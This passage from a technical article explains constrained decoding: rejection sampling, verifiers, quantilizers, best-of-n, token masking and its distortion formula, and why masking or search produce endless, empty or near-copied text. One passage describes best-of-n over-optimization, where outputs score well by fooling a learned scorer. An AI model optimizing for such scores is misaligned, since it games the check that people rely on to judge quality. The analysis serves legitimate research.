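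A developer can estimate in advance how much accuracy will improve when a verifier rejects answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 language models as solvers with the same 12 as verifiers and let each solver try up to ten times to produce an answer the verifier accepted. The improvement calculated from the verifier's errors in a single round predicted the measured improvement well, and the prediction was better with ten attempts than with three.

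Adding more checkers has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the data that Iyengar analyzed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If each judge has a 75 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of seven judges voting independently has a 93 per cent chance of accepting it. Voting makes the accepted answers less accurate when it increases acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of correct ones. Iyengar found that this happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

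*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient output filter can distinguish some harmful outputs from safe ones, so engineering cannot remove every such error.

### Taking the first acceptable output, the top fraction or the best of n

Many checkers give each output a score instead of a pass or a fail. A developer can take the first output that scores above a threshold, or rank a batch of outputs and choose from the top. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score.

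Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a milder rule called the quantilizer, which returns a random output from the top fraction q of the model's distribution. To approximate a quantilizer with q at 0.1, a program can draw 1,000 outputs and pick one at random from the 100 with the highest scores. As q approaches zero, a quantilizer becomes a maximizer, which always returns the highest-scoring output the model can produce.

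The three rules move the model's distribution by different amounts. The last column assumes that Z and q are 0.01 and that n is 100:

| Rule | Largest factor by which any output's probability can grow | KL divergence from the model (natural logarithms) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acceptable output | 1/Z | log(1/Z) | 4.61 |
| Random output from the top fraction q | 1/q | log(1/q) | 4.61 |
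| Best of n | n | at most log n − (n − 1)/n | at most 3.62 |

The first two rows have the same form because a quantilizer is a filter whose threshold is set so that the acceptance rate equals q. In the third row, best-of-n can return an output only if it appears among the n draws, which happens with at most n times its original probability. Researchers first used the KL formula for best-of-n as an approximation and later showed that it is an upper limit (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*). Best-of-100 stays closer to the model than sampling from the top 1 per cent does, partly because all 100 draws miss the top 1 per cent about 37 per cent of the time.

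A fixed threshold guarantees that every output scores above it but doesn't limit how far the output distribution moves from the model's. A fixed q or n limits that movement but guarantees no minimum score. Suppose the score is perfect in the earlier example, where 99 per cent of draws violate the rule. Redrawing until an output passes always returns a good one, but it can make a flaw 100 times as common. Best-of-10 limits that increase to a factor of ten, but it returns a violation 90 per cent of the time, because all ten draws are bad that often. A random choice from the top tenth also returns a violation 90 per cent of the time, because only a tenth of that group is good.

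A quantilizer is meant mainly to limit the growth. If the model's ordinary outputs do a certain amount of harm on average, outputs from the top fraction q do at most 1/q times as much, however badly the score reflects the harm. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this offers little advantage over sampling from the model directly, because every reduction in q that makes the system more capable also weakens the guarantee. One reader replied that the fair comparison is with a maximizer, which has no such guarantee. Another noted that the argument requires a limit on how far an output's score can exceed its true value. Without that limit, an output too rare to appear in any test could do enough harm to dominate the average.

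Choosing the highest score is risky when the score is learned from examples. Welleck and colleagues explain that, for unusual outputs, a learned score usually differs from what people want, so best-of-n with a large n may find outputs that score well but are bad. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Suppose 1 per cent of a model's outputs receive the top score, and nine in ten of these are nonsense that fools the scorer, while all other outputs are good. A single unfiltered output is nonsense 0.9 per cent of the time. That rises to 1.8 per cent if the developer accepts any output scoring in the top half, and to 9 per cent if the developer accepts only those in the top tenth. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 outputs gives nonsense 8.6 per cent of the time, and picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 gives nonsense 90 per cent of the time.

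Drawing more outputs helps if most of the highest-scoring ones are correct. Iyengar shows that as n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the highest scores. A developer can estimate that share by having people grade a sample of the highest-scoring outputs, but can't tell it from the average accuracy over all accepted outputs.

### Whose text a toxicity filter removes

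A filter's wrongful rejections also change the mix of acceptable text, because the error rate is rarely the same for every kind of text. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's harmless replies are in a minority dialect, and a toxicity classifier wrongly rejects 40 per cent of these but only 5 per cent of the rest. If the program redraws until a reply passes, the dialect's share of harmless replies falls from 10 to 6.6 per cent. If it blocks without redrawing, a harmless reply in the dialect is eight times as likely as other harmless replies to be replaced by a refusal.

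Two papers from 2021 found losses of this kind in language models. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, reported that reducing toxicity, as measured by an automatic classifier, also made models worse at covering text about marginalized groups or in their dialects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that models became less useful for African-American English and for text that mentions minority identities. They attributed this to the data used to teach systems what is toxic, in which harmless features of such text correlate with the toxic label. Both papers tested retraining and steering as well as filtering, so filtering can't account for all of the loss.

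Welbl and colleagues also found that after strong measures against toxicity, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the text it still scored as toxic. Bayes' rule predicts this. The filter in the earlier example wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good outputs. If 2.4 per cent of draws violate the rule, 11 per cent of its rejections are correct, but if only 0.1 per cent do, about 0.5 per cent are correct. As a model violates the rule less often, a larger share of the filter's rejections falls on harmless text, so it matters more whose text is wrongly rejected.

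Hewitt and colleagues raise a similar concern that truncation may leave a model unable to discuss names and topics already rare in its training data.

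## Rejecting tokens one at a time

Whole-output rejection is impractical when the model rarely satisfies the constraint. Token masking needs only one pass, because the program removes the forbidden tokens before each draw. But its outputs generally don't follow the conditional distribution g, and a short formula gives the error for each output.

### How masking works

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A parser, a program that tracks the prefix's position in a grammar, then allows a token if at least one valid output begins with the prefix followed by that token. It allows the token that ends the output only if the prefix is already a valid output. The masking program sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum and draws one token. It adds this token to the prefix and never changes it.

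The sum is the valid mass at that step, the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens. Suppose a model has just opened a JSON object and gives 0.7 to a quotation mark, 0.2 to white space and 0.1 to a letter. JSON forbids a letter there, so the valid mass is 0.9, and masking raises the probability of the quotation mark from 0.7 to about 0.78.

Every output that finishes on its own under a mask is valid. But most parsers allow any token that can lead to a valid output, however long that output would be. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a program stopping after a fixed number of tokens may therefore return an object that lacks its closing brackets.

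A program can get the same distribution without a mask by drawing a token from the full vocabulary, testing it, and drawing again from the same prefix if the test fails. As with whole outputs, the expected number of draws is one over the probability of passing, here the valid mass. Lipkin and colleagues speed up this process by removing each rejected token so that it can't be drawn again. Their program usually tests only a small part of the vocabulary, which helps when each test is slow.

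The proof for whole outputs applies to this redrawing too, so each token is drawn exactly from the model's distribution given that the token is allowed. To sample from g, the program would instead have to condition each token on the finished output being valid. The distortion comes from keeping the prefix and redrawing only the forbidden token. If the program discarded the whole prefix at the first forbidden token and started again from the prompt, it would sample from g exactly, because it would abandon only outputs that were certain to fail.

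### The distortion formula

Let m₁, m₂ and so on be the valid masses at the successive steps of an output y, and let M(y) be their product. Masking divides the probability of each token by the valid mass at its step, so the probability q(y) that masking produces a valid output y is

q(y) = [p(y₁) / m₁] · [p(y₂ | y₁) / m₂] · … = p(y) / M(y).

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive this expression. Conditioning divides p(y) by Z, which is the same number for every output. Comparing the two gives the distortion of each output:

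q(y) / g(y) = Z / M(y).

The valid mass at a step is small when the model puts most of its probability on forbidden tokens. An output with many such steps has a small M(y), so masking produces it more often than conditioning would. The extra probability comes from outputs that the model could write without coming near a violation.

Masking produces an output too often if its product M(y) is below the acceptance rate Z, and too rarely if M(y) is above Z. Since q(y) · M(y) equals p(y), and the p(y) of all valid outputs add up to Z, the average of M(y) over the outputs that masking produces is Z. If M(y) is the same for every valid output, it therefore equals Z, and there is no distortion.

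### The five-bit example

In the toy model from the first section, which picks each digit at random, the valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Under a mask, the first digit is 0 half the time, because the parser allows both digits. After a 0, the parser allows only 0 for the remaining four digits, so masking produces 00000 with probability 1/2, compared with 1/17 under conditioning.

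The formula gives the same result. The first step of 00000 has a valid mass of 1 and the other four each have a valid mass of 1/2, so M is 1/16. In strings that start with 1, no digit is ever forbidden, so M is 1.

| | 00000 | Each string that starts with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the model, p | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Product of valid masses, M | 1/16 | 1 |
| Probability under masking, p/M | 1/2 | 1/32 |
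| Probability under conditioning, p/Z | 1/17 | 1/17 |
| Masking divided by conditioning, Z/M | 8.5 | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues, who introduced this grammar, also tried it on Mixtral with a prompt asking for a binary string ending in 1. The mask cut the share of strings ending in 1 from about 90 per cent to 30 per cent, because every string that began with 0 had to become 00000.

In their sketch of the model's probabilities, the first digit is 0 or 1 with probability 0.45 each, and the model stops after 00000 with a probability of one in 100 million, since that string doesn't follow the prompt. Without masking, the model would write 00000 and stop about twice in ten billion tries, but masking produces that string half the time. The tiny probability of stopping is a factor of p(y), but it is also a factor of M(y) because stopping is the only allowed choice, so the two cancel. Masking makes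 a token certain whenever the parser allows no other, however low the token's probability under the model.

A second toy example, from Dang and colleagues, requires exactly one 1 in a string of three random digits. Conditioning gives 100, 010 and 001 a probability of 1/3 each, while masking gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Once the 1 appears, the parser forbids a second, so the earlier the 1 comes, the more steps there are at which half the probability is forbidden. The skew grows with length. With ten digits, masking puts the 1 first in half of the strings and last in one in 512, whereas conditioning puts it in each position a tenth of the time.

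### When masking is exact and when it goes wrong

A rule that restricts only the first token causes no distortion. For example, if an answer must begin with "Yes" or "No" but may continue in any way, the valid mass at the first step is the same for every valid answer, and it is 1 at every later step.

Masking is exact for a rule about a later token only if the valid tokens at that position have the same total probability whatever came before. In the toy model, masking is exact for the rule "the third digit must be 1", because a 1 has probability 1/2 after every pair of digits. In a language model, the probability of a 1 would vary with the first two digits, so masking would produce too many strings whose first two digits make a 1 unlikely.

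Masking distorts a model's output distribution when some openings are more likely than others to lead to a valid output. Frequent violations don't by themselves cause distortion. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give an example with two valid outputs, "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60 per cent of the time and with "b" 40 per cent of the time. After an initial "a" it stops with probability 0.1. After "b" it writes "a" with probability 0.01 and then always stops. The model therefore produces "a" with probability 0.06 and "ba" with probability 0.004, so "ba" makes up 6.25 per cent of its valid outputs. Masking produces "ba" 40 per cent of the time, because it doesn't change the probabilities of the first choice and then forces the only valid continuation.

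If the model wrote "a" after "b" with probability 0.1 instead, both products would be 0.1. Masking would then match conditioning exactly, even though the unmasked model would still break the rule nine times in ten. The gap between masking and conditioning depends on how much M(y) differs between valid outputs, not on its absolute size.

The acceptance rate limits the total error. Because M(y) can't exceed 1, masking never makes a valid output less probable than it was under the model, where its probability was Z · g(y). Each valid output therefore keeps at least a fraction Z of its conditional probability, and masking shifts at most 1 − Z of the total probability to the wrong outputs. If a model satisfies a constraint 98 per cent of the time, this limit is 2 per cent.

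However, the shifted probability can all land on a few rare outputs. In the previous section, GPT-2 large continued "Donald" with "Trump" 96 per cent of the time. A model with the same tendency might begin 2 per cent of its texts with "Donald" and never mention Trump in the others. Only 0.08 per cent of its texts would then be about another Donald. If a developer rejects every text that contains "Trump", that share stays at about 0.08 per cent. If the developer masks the word instead, every text that begins with "Donald" has to be about another Donald, and the share rises to 2 per cent.

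The acceptance rate in this example is about 98 per cent. Under the bound in the previous section, rejecting whole outputs with that acceptance rate can make a flaw at most 2 per cent more common than it was in the model. Masking made one kind of text 25 times as common. Masking can therefore make rare outputs much more common even when the acceptance rate is high.

Rewriting the grammar doesn't reduce the distortion if the set of valid outputs stays the same, though the new grammar may run much faster or slower. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars that accept the same strings allow the same tokens after every prefix, so they produce identical masks.

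### What each step costs

The KL divergence between the masked and the original distribution of the next token is log(1/m), where m is the valid mass at that step. A valid mass of 1/2 gives a divergence of one bit, and a valid mass of 1/1,000 gives about ten bits. The masked distribution is the closest to the model's of all distributions over the allowed tokens, by the same algebra that showed g to be the closest valid distribution to p for whole outputs.

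Taking the closest distribution at every step doesn't give the closest distribution over whole outputs. In the five-bit example, masking adds no divergence from the original model at the first step, but in half of runs it adds one bit of divergence at each of the other four steps, for an average of 2 bits. Conditioning adds 0.68 bits at the first step by making an initial 0 rare, so only one run in 17 adds divergence at the later steps. Its average total is 0.91 bits, the minimum for this constraint. The other 1.09 bits of masking's divergence are distortion.

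Reddy and colleagues call the total penalty along the path the "projection tax" and use it to explain why a mask can lead to wrong answers. The tax includes log(1/Z), which no method can avoid, so a high tax doesn't always mean much distortion. In their example, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return a JSON object that contains only the final answer. The model would normally begin with ordinary words, so it gives the opening brace very little probability, and the first few steps add a lot to the tax. Under the mask, the model answers 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14.

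But every valid output in this format starts with the same brace, quotation marks and field name. The small valid masses at those steps are therefore factors of every M(y) and of Z, so they cancel. If the model is about equally likely to close the object after each possible answer, rejecting whole outputs would produce 27 about as often as masking does, but would take many more draws. The error more likely occurs because the format makes the model answer before working through the problem. That is a weakness of g itself, so a more exact sampler wouldn't correct it.

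Top-k and top-p sampling are masks too, and the same formula applies to them. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares rescaling at every step with rescaling once over all the texts that survive the truncation. It shows that rescaling at every step can reverse which of two texts is more probable, and that the divergence between the two methods can grow in proportion to the length of the text. With p at 0.9, the tokens that top-p keeps always have a total probability of at least 0.9, which limits the divergence to about 0.15 bits per token. A grammar guarantees no such minimum, because the model may give almost no probability to the only token the grammar allows. The distortion isn't always harmful, since in most of the paper's settings rescaling at every step produced text that was more like human writing.

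### The correct next-token rule

A program can sample from g one token at a time if it knows the future validity of each prefix, h(prefix). This is the probability that the model ends with a valid output when it continues freely from that prefix. It equals the acceptance rate Z for the empty prefix and 1 for a finished valid output.

The model draws a token t and goes on to finish validly with probability p(t | prefix) · h(prefix + t). It finishes validly by any route with probability h(prefix). Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of t given that the output will be valid:

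g(t | prefix) = p(t | prefix) · h(prefix + t) / h(prefix).

Each token's probability is multiplied by the ratio of future validity, h, after the token to h before it. When these probabilities are multiplied over a whole output, every value of h except the first and last appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves p(y) · 1/Z, which is g(y).

In the five-bit example, the empty prefix has a future validity of 17/32. After a first digit of 0, the model writes four more zeros one time in 16, so the future validity falls to 1/16. After a first digit of 1, it rises to 1. The correct rule multiplies the original probability of 1/2 for an initial 0 by 2/17, which gives 1/17, and raises the probability of an initial 1 to 16/17. After the first digit, masking and the correct rule give the same probabilities.

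Alpay and Senturk identify this rule as Doob's h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on where it ends. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) traces the transform to work by Doob in 1957. The rule doesn't depend on writing from left to right, and the same paper applies it to masked diffusion models, which start from blanks and fill in the text over several steps.

Masking follows the same rule with a cruder version of h. Park and colleagues observe that masking replaces every future validity above zero with 1. It therefore treats a token that leads to a valid output nine times in ten the same as one that does so once in a billion tries. Masking is correct at a step only if all allowed tokens have equal future validity. Otherwise, according to Alpay and Senturk, the divergence between the masked and correct distributions at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the highest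 future validity to the lowest. For the first digit of the toy example, this limit is 4 bits and the actual divergence is 1.09 bits.

Lipkin and colleagues describe how this goes wrong in ordinary text when no word may have more than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. Since "mortg" already has five letters, the next token has to end the word, and the model assigns almost no probability to any token that does.

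Suppose the model had given "mortg" a probability of 0.9 and "rate" a probability of 0.1, and that it would finish validly once in 10,000 tries after "mortg" and every time after "rate". Masking allows "mortg" because a valid ending exists, so it picks "mortg" nine times in ten, while the correct rule picks it about once in 1,100. The low valid mass shows up only at the next step, when a program that never revisits its choices can no longer switch to "rate". *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls such sampling myopic, because the program looks only one token ahead.

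Applying the correct rule requires computing future validity, which is rarely feasible. A parser can check from the grammar alone whether a valid ending exists, but future validity also depends on how probable the model makes each ending, and there are far too many endings to add up their probabilities one by one. A program also cannot reuse the result for one prefix on another at the same point in the grammar, because the model's probabilities depend on the whole prefix.

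*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that even a simple constraint can make the exact calculation intractable. The proof starts from a logical formula and a model that writes a random true or false value for each variable in it. The model then stops if the values satisfy the formula, and otherwise writes one more token before stopping. The constraint is that the output has the shorter length, which is easy to check by counting tokens. But the acceptance rate equals the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly would also give the number of solutions, which nobody knows how to count efficiently. Practical samplers that aim for g therefore estimate future validity, for example from earlier samples or with a smaller model.

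## How rejection leads to endless, empty or nonsensical text

The distortion from token masking doesn't by itself make any single output worse, so there must be a further cause when text never ends, breaks off or stops making sense. Nonsense can pass a filter on whole outputs, as an earlier section explained, but the failures below arise when a program removes tokens while the model is writing or searches for the most probable text instead of sampling.

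### Text that never ends

If the end token, which finishes an output, has a probability of at least 1 per cent at every step, the chance that the output is still going after t tokens is at most 0.99 to the power of t. This bound shrinks toward zero as t grows, so the model eventually stops with probability 1.

Truncation can prevent a model from ending its text. Suppose that at every step a model gives ten words a probability of 9.9 per cent each and the end token the remaining 1 per cent. Without truncation, its outputs average 100 tokens. Top-k sampling with k at 10 keeps the ten words and removes the end token at every step, so the text never ends. Top-p sampling with p at 0.95 does the same.

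*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. It constructs a model that always stops under unfiltered sampling but ranks the end token last at every step. Any procedure that drops at least the lowest-ranked token then writes forever with probability 1. Such procedures include top-k sampling, top-p sampling, greedy decoding (which always takes the most probable token) and beam search (which extends several of the most probable prefixes in parallel). The proof shows that such a model can exist, but it does not show that trained models behave this way.

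Conditioning can't produce endless text, because g contains only finished outputs. In the ten-word example, no finished output survives the truncation, so the acceptance rate is zero and g doesn't exist. A program that tested whole outputs would never return anything. Truncating at each step hides the problem, because the program keeps producing words.

Welleck and colleagues measured how often generated text runs on without ending. They trained small recurrent networks, an older type of language model, on sentences from Wikipedia. They then gave each network the first ten tokens of a sentence and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Sampling without truncation never reached this limit. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, reached it on 12.35 per cent of prompts with one type of network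 and 1.53 per cent with another. The truncated methods, top-k and top-p sampling, reached it at most 0.13 per cent of the time, even at very strict settings such as k at 2 or p at 0.2. The smallest version of GPT-2, under greedy decoding, reached a limit of 500 tokens on 37.91 per cent of prompts.

Their simplest remedy is never to remove the end token. Rescaling then gives it at least its original probability, so if the model always gives that token some minimum probability above zero, the text must eventually end. Almost every continuation ended under this rule, and they attribute the few exceptions to the limit on length. The text can still repeat itself before it ends.

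Greedy decoding needs a different remedy, because it stops only when the end token ranks first. The team built a self-terminating model, in which the probability of ending rises at every step and is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ after t tokens, where ε is a small number that the developer chooses. Once this probability passes one half, the end token must rank first. This takes at most about 700 tokens when ε is 0.001 but can take about 6,900 when ε is 0.0001, which explains why some continuations still reached the 1,500-token limit at the smaller setting.

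The self-terminating GPT-2 used an ε of 0.0025, which guarantees an ending after about 280 tokens, and none of its continuations reached 500. But its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 20.92 to 27.25. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) proposes a version meant to reduce this loss, in which the probability of ending doesn't have to rise at every step. Text that is guaranteed to end can still be nonsensical. One of the self-terminating continuations repeated "of the Order" several times before reaching "the British Empire".

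### Endless white space in JSON

OpenAI's JSON mode restricts a model's reply to valid JSON. OpenAI's developer page *Structured outputs*, whose examples now use GPT-6 Astra, still warns that if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may produce "an unending stream of whitespace" until it reaches the token limit. To prevent this, the service returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation. Microsoft's *JSON mode* documentation repeats the warning and shows the error. Both companies recommend a newer feature that also enforces a schema, a list of the fields the reply must contain.

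A mask can produce such a stream even if it always allows a token that leads to a valid object. Suppose the prompt asks a question without mentioning JSON. At the start of its reply, the model gives white space a probability of 0.02 and an opening brace 0.0001, and almost all the rest goes to ordinary words. The mask keeps only the white space and the brace, because JSON allows white space before an object. It removes the end token because an empty reply isn't valid JSON. Rescaling then raises the probability of white space to 0.995. If the model's probabilities stay the same after each blank, the reply begins with about 200 blanks on average.

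With conditioning by whole-output rejection, about 98 per cent of accepted replies would begin with the brace, compared with 0.5 per cent under the mask. This is because each extra blank makes a reply 50 times less probable in the model's own distribution, assuming that the number of blanks doesn't affect whether the model completes the object. However, each accepted reply would take at least nearly 10,000 draws.

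The 200 blanks do end, but such a run may continue forever if each blank makes another more likely. Suppose each blank halves the probability of drawing the brace at the next step. Starting from 0.5 per cent, the probabilities for all steps add up to only 1 per cent, so at least 99 per cent of replies never get past the white space, although a valid object remains possible at every step.

*Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) provides some controlled evidence of this kind of failure. Its method enforces a grammar on diffusion language models and ensures that the unfinished text can always become valid. Some outputs were still invalid, and all of them had reached exactly the maximum length, with the model repeating content such as spaces or newlines.

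Asking for JSON makes the brace more probable, but may not always be enough. In *Malformed Function Calling JSON response*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user estimated that tabs and newlines filled the rest of the token limit in about 20 per cent of forced JSON calls, even though the prompt asked for JSON several times. Longer replies failed more often. Another thread, *Structured output returned 138 k blank/newline characters in JSON response*, concerns the newer feature. Both threads are user complaints, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is across all users. Together AI's *Troubleshooting structured output generation* lists repeated newlines among the common symptoms of malformed JSON on its service.

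The model can also write long runs of white space after a complete object. A user in *Structured output with responses API returns tons of \n\n\n\n* suggested that the service lets the model keep writing after the closing brace. The mask then allows both the end token and white space, so it can't force the model to stop. A grammar that limits optional white space would prevent long runs before and after the object. It would exclude some valid JSON, but the model could still express the same data.

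Models can also repeat themselves without a mask. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* describes models that write endless hyphens while aligning the columns of a long Markdown table. A mask makes such loops harder to escape when it removes the words that would have ended them.

### Sentences that have to continue or stop

A grammar mask ensures that the prefix has at least one valid continuation, and *ChopChop* (2025) calls such a prefix completable. But the model may give every valid continuation a very low probability, and the mask still forces it to follow one.

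A constraint on length shows the effect clearly, because every prefix shorter than the required length can still be completed to a valid output. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel had a small Chinese-to-English translation model produce sentences with an exact number of tokens. One method was beam search with a mask that blocked the end token until the required length and then forced it. The other, unlike the mask, took into account how likely each prefix was to lead to an output of the right length. It used a classifier to estimate this probability and added the logarithm of the estimate to the prefix's score.

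The source sentence quotes a man named Andrada as saying that rain won't help the situation. The last column compares the probabilities that the translation model itself gives to the two outputs:

| Required tokens | End token blocked, then forced | Search with estimated future validity | Second output's probability divided by the first's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Andrada said: "It's | "It does not help improve the situation." | 12 |
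| 12 | Andrada said: "It's not | Andrada said: "It does not. | 0.3 |
| 14 | Andrada said, "It's not going to | Andrada said: "It does not help improve." | 940 |
| 16 | Andrada said: "It's raining that doesn't | Andrada said: "It does not help improve the situation." | 9,000 |

At 16 tokens, the model assigns the complete sentence about 9,000 times the probability of the fragment. The masked search missed the sentence because its scores didn't account for how many tokens were left. By the time the program forced the end token, the model gave that token very little probability, but no other token was allowed. At 12 tokens, both methods failed.

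The researchers selected these examples, but the broader results support the same conclusion. With the length set to that of a human translation and five prefixes kept at each step, the search with the classifier found the more probable output 62.5 per cent of the time and the masked search 26.4 per cent; the rest were ties. The classifier also raised a score for similarity in meaning to the human translation from 59.9 to 63.9. The broken sentences therefore come mainly from the procedure, since the model could produce better sentences of the required length.

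Grammars for code and data can clash with a model in a similar way. *Lost in Space* (2025) calls this mismatch a recognized problem and cites DOMINO, a system that works out allowed sequences of tokens in advance and uses the model's probabilities to choose among them.

Filters that interrupt a reply can also leave fragments. OpenAI tells developers to check why a reply ended, because a content filter may have stopped it halfway through a JSON object. A developer who doesn't check may mistake the fragment for a model failure. OpenAI returns safety refusals separately from the structured reply, so a refusal doesn't have to fit the JSON schema.

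### Blocking phrases and getting near copies

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which may contain private information or copyrighted text. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to prevent this. The first redraws the whole output if it matches the training data, but returns nothing if the model assigns too high a probability to the memorized text. The second, MemFree, checks each token before adding it. If the token would complete a sequence of, for example, ten tokens that occurs in the training data, MemFree removes it and chooses another.

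They tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models whose training data is public. The filter blocked every ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in that data. It compressed these sequences into a 1.6-gigabyte data structure that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally blocks an unlisted one. The models received 50 tokens from a training document and wrote the next 50, always choosing the most probable token that the filter allowed.

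MemFree greatly reduced the similarity between the outputs and the original documents, and it had little effect when the unfiltered output was not similar to them. But some outputs remained close copies, with a misspelled word, different punctuation or spacing, or "&" in place of "and". In 0.16 per cent of cases, the filter made the output noticeably more similar to the original.

Near copies arise because the filter changes so few tokens. After the model writes one different token, every ten-token sequence that includes it doesn't match the training data, so the model can copy nine more tokens before the filter rejects another. Most of the prefix is still the memorized passage, so the most probable next token is usually the one from the original.

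A simple example shows how much of this comes from blocking one token at a time. Suppose a model recites a memorized passage nine times in ten and otherwise writes something new that passes the filter. After nine memorized tokens, it gives the next memorized token a probability of 0.999, and the remaining 0.001 goes to misspellings and other small changes. If a program blocks that tenth token and continues, 90 per cent of the outputs are near copies. If it instead redraws the whole output whenever ten tokens match, fewer than 1 per cent of the outputs are near copies, because the model rarely makes such a change on its own.

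Conditioning would not help if most of the outputs that pass the filter were near copies, because the filter tests for exact matches while the developer wants to prevent copying. Ippolito and colleagues therefore argue for a broader definition of memorization that includes close paraphrases. They also caution that a looser test would flag some text that people wouldn't consider copied.

### Why the most probable output is often empty

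A search for the most probable output can return an empty reply that a sampler would almost never draw (see the first section). In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida and colleagues calculate how little bad training data can cause this, even in a model that matches its training distribution exactly.

Suppose a task has N equally good outputs, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead, chosen evenly. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. The bad outputs come out on top when

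ε/10 > (1 − ε)/N.

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, a bad translation ranks first only if more than a third of the examples are bad. A scientific abstract might be written in 2¹⁰⁰ different ways, so a bad fraction of about 8 in 10³⁰ is enough. If one example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model must rank a bad abstract first, although a sampler would draw a bad one only once in a trillion tries.

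Repetition can become the most probable output in the same way. A sentence can be translated in many ways but copied unchanged in only one, so the probability of copying isn't split among variants. Even if a model copies its input only once in a billion tries, the copy becomes more probable than any single translation once the sentence is long enough.

However, searching for the most probable text avoids some of the errors that spoil samples, because those errors take many different forms. Suppose each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A typical sample then contains about ten errors, and only about one sample in 38,000 contains none. But the most probable story has no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong.

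Yoshida and colleagues used an exact search to find the most probable outputs of several models. These were empty for 57.7 per cent of sentences given to the translation model, 28.7 per cent of prompts given to a small story model and 70.7 per cent of prompts given to LLaMA-7B, an openly available model from 2023. Two versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions returned empty outputs less often, for 16 and 7.7 per cent of prompts, but one sometimes gave a placeholder for "no output" and the other often repeated part of the prompt. The models are old, but the argument applies even to a perfect model, so better training alone may not solve the problem.

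The translation model's most probable output was empty more often for longer sentences, even though the probability of the empty output fell as sentences grew. The number of good translations increases so quickly with sentence length that the probability of each one falls even faster than that of the empty output.

### How a length constraint removes the problem

The researchers then searched for the most probable output of a given length. For a Chinese headline about an explosion in Thailand, the translation model's best outputs were:

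| Required tokens | Most probable output | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | (empty) | 1 in 2,700 |
| 4 | Four people died | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 | Four people were killed. | 1 in 17,500 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 1 in 41,000 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 1 in 15,000 |

The empty output is more probable than any of the translations, though sampling would produce it only about once in 2,700 tries. Requiring 12 tokens removes it and leaves a fluent translation that includes most of the details. The researchers found that the best outputs of a given length were nearly always good if the length left room for a complete sentence. This was also true of the story model.

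Here, a constraint removes degenerate output instead of causing it. It doesn't change the relative odds of the good outputs, so a search among the valid outputs finds a good one. But the exact search was too slow for outputs longer than 12 tokens, so this result covers only short outputs.

A fixed length wouldn't prevent LLaMA-7B from repeating its prompt. For that model, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a prefix would lead to an output that a separate scoring model rated as good. People preferred the outputs of beam search with this classifier 55 per cent of the time and those of ordinary beam search 30.5 per cent. Even when ordinary beam search produced some text, the classifier's version scored higher 59.9 per cent of the time and lower 19 per cent, so the improvement didn't come only from avoiding empty replies. But the classifier selected for general quality as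 well as against degenerate text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing degenerate text.

A constraint can also make the most probable output worse. When LLaMA-7B's most probable output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. Suppose a model gives such an answer a probability of 90 per cent, an empty reply 1 per cent, and each of a hundred longer replies 0.09 per cent. A search for the most probable output returns the answer. If a filter forbids that answer but allows an empty reply, the search always returns the empty reply, while sampling from g returns it 10 per cent of the time. If the filter also required the reply to contain text, neither method would return an empty reply.

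## How large the effect of token masking is in practice

Masking can make an output thousands of times more probable than conditioning would, but toy examples don't show how often this happens with real models and grammars, or whether users get worse results when it does. Different experiments address these two questions.

### How far masking moves the distribution

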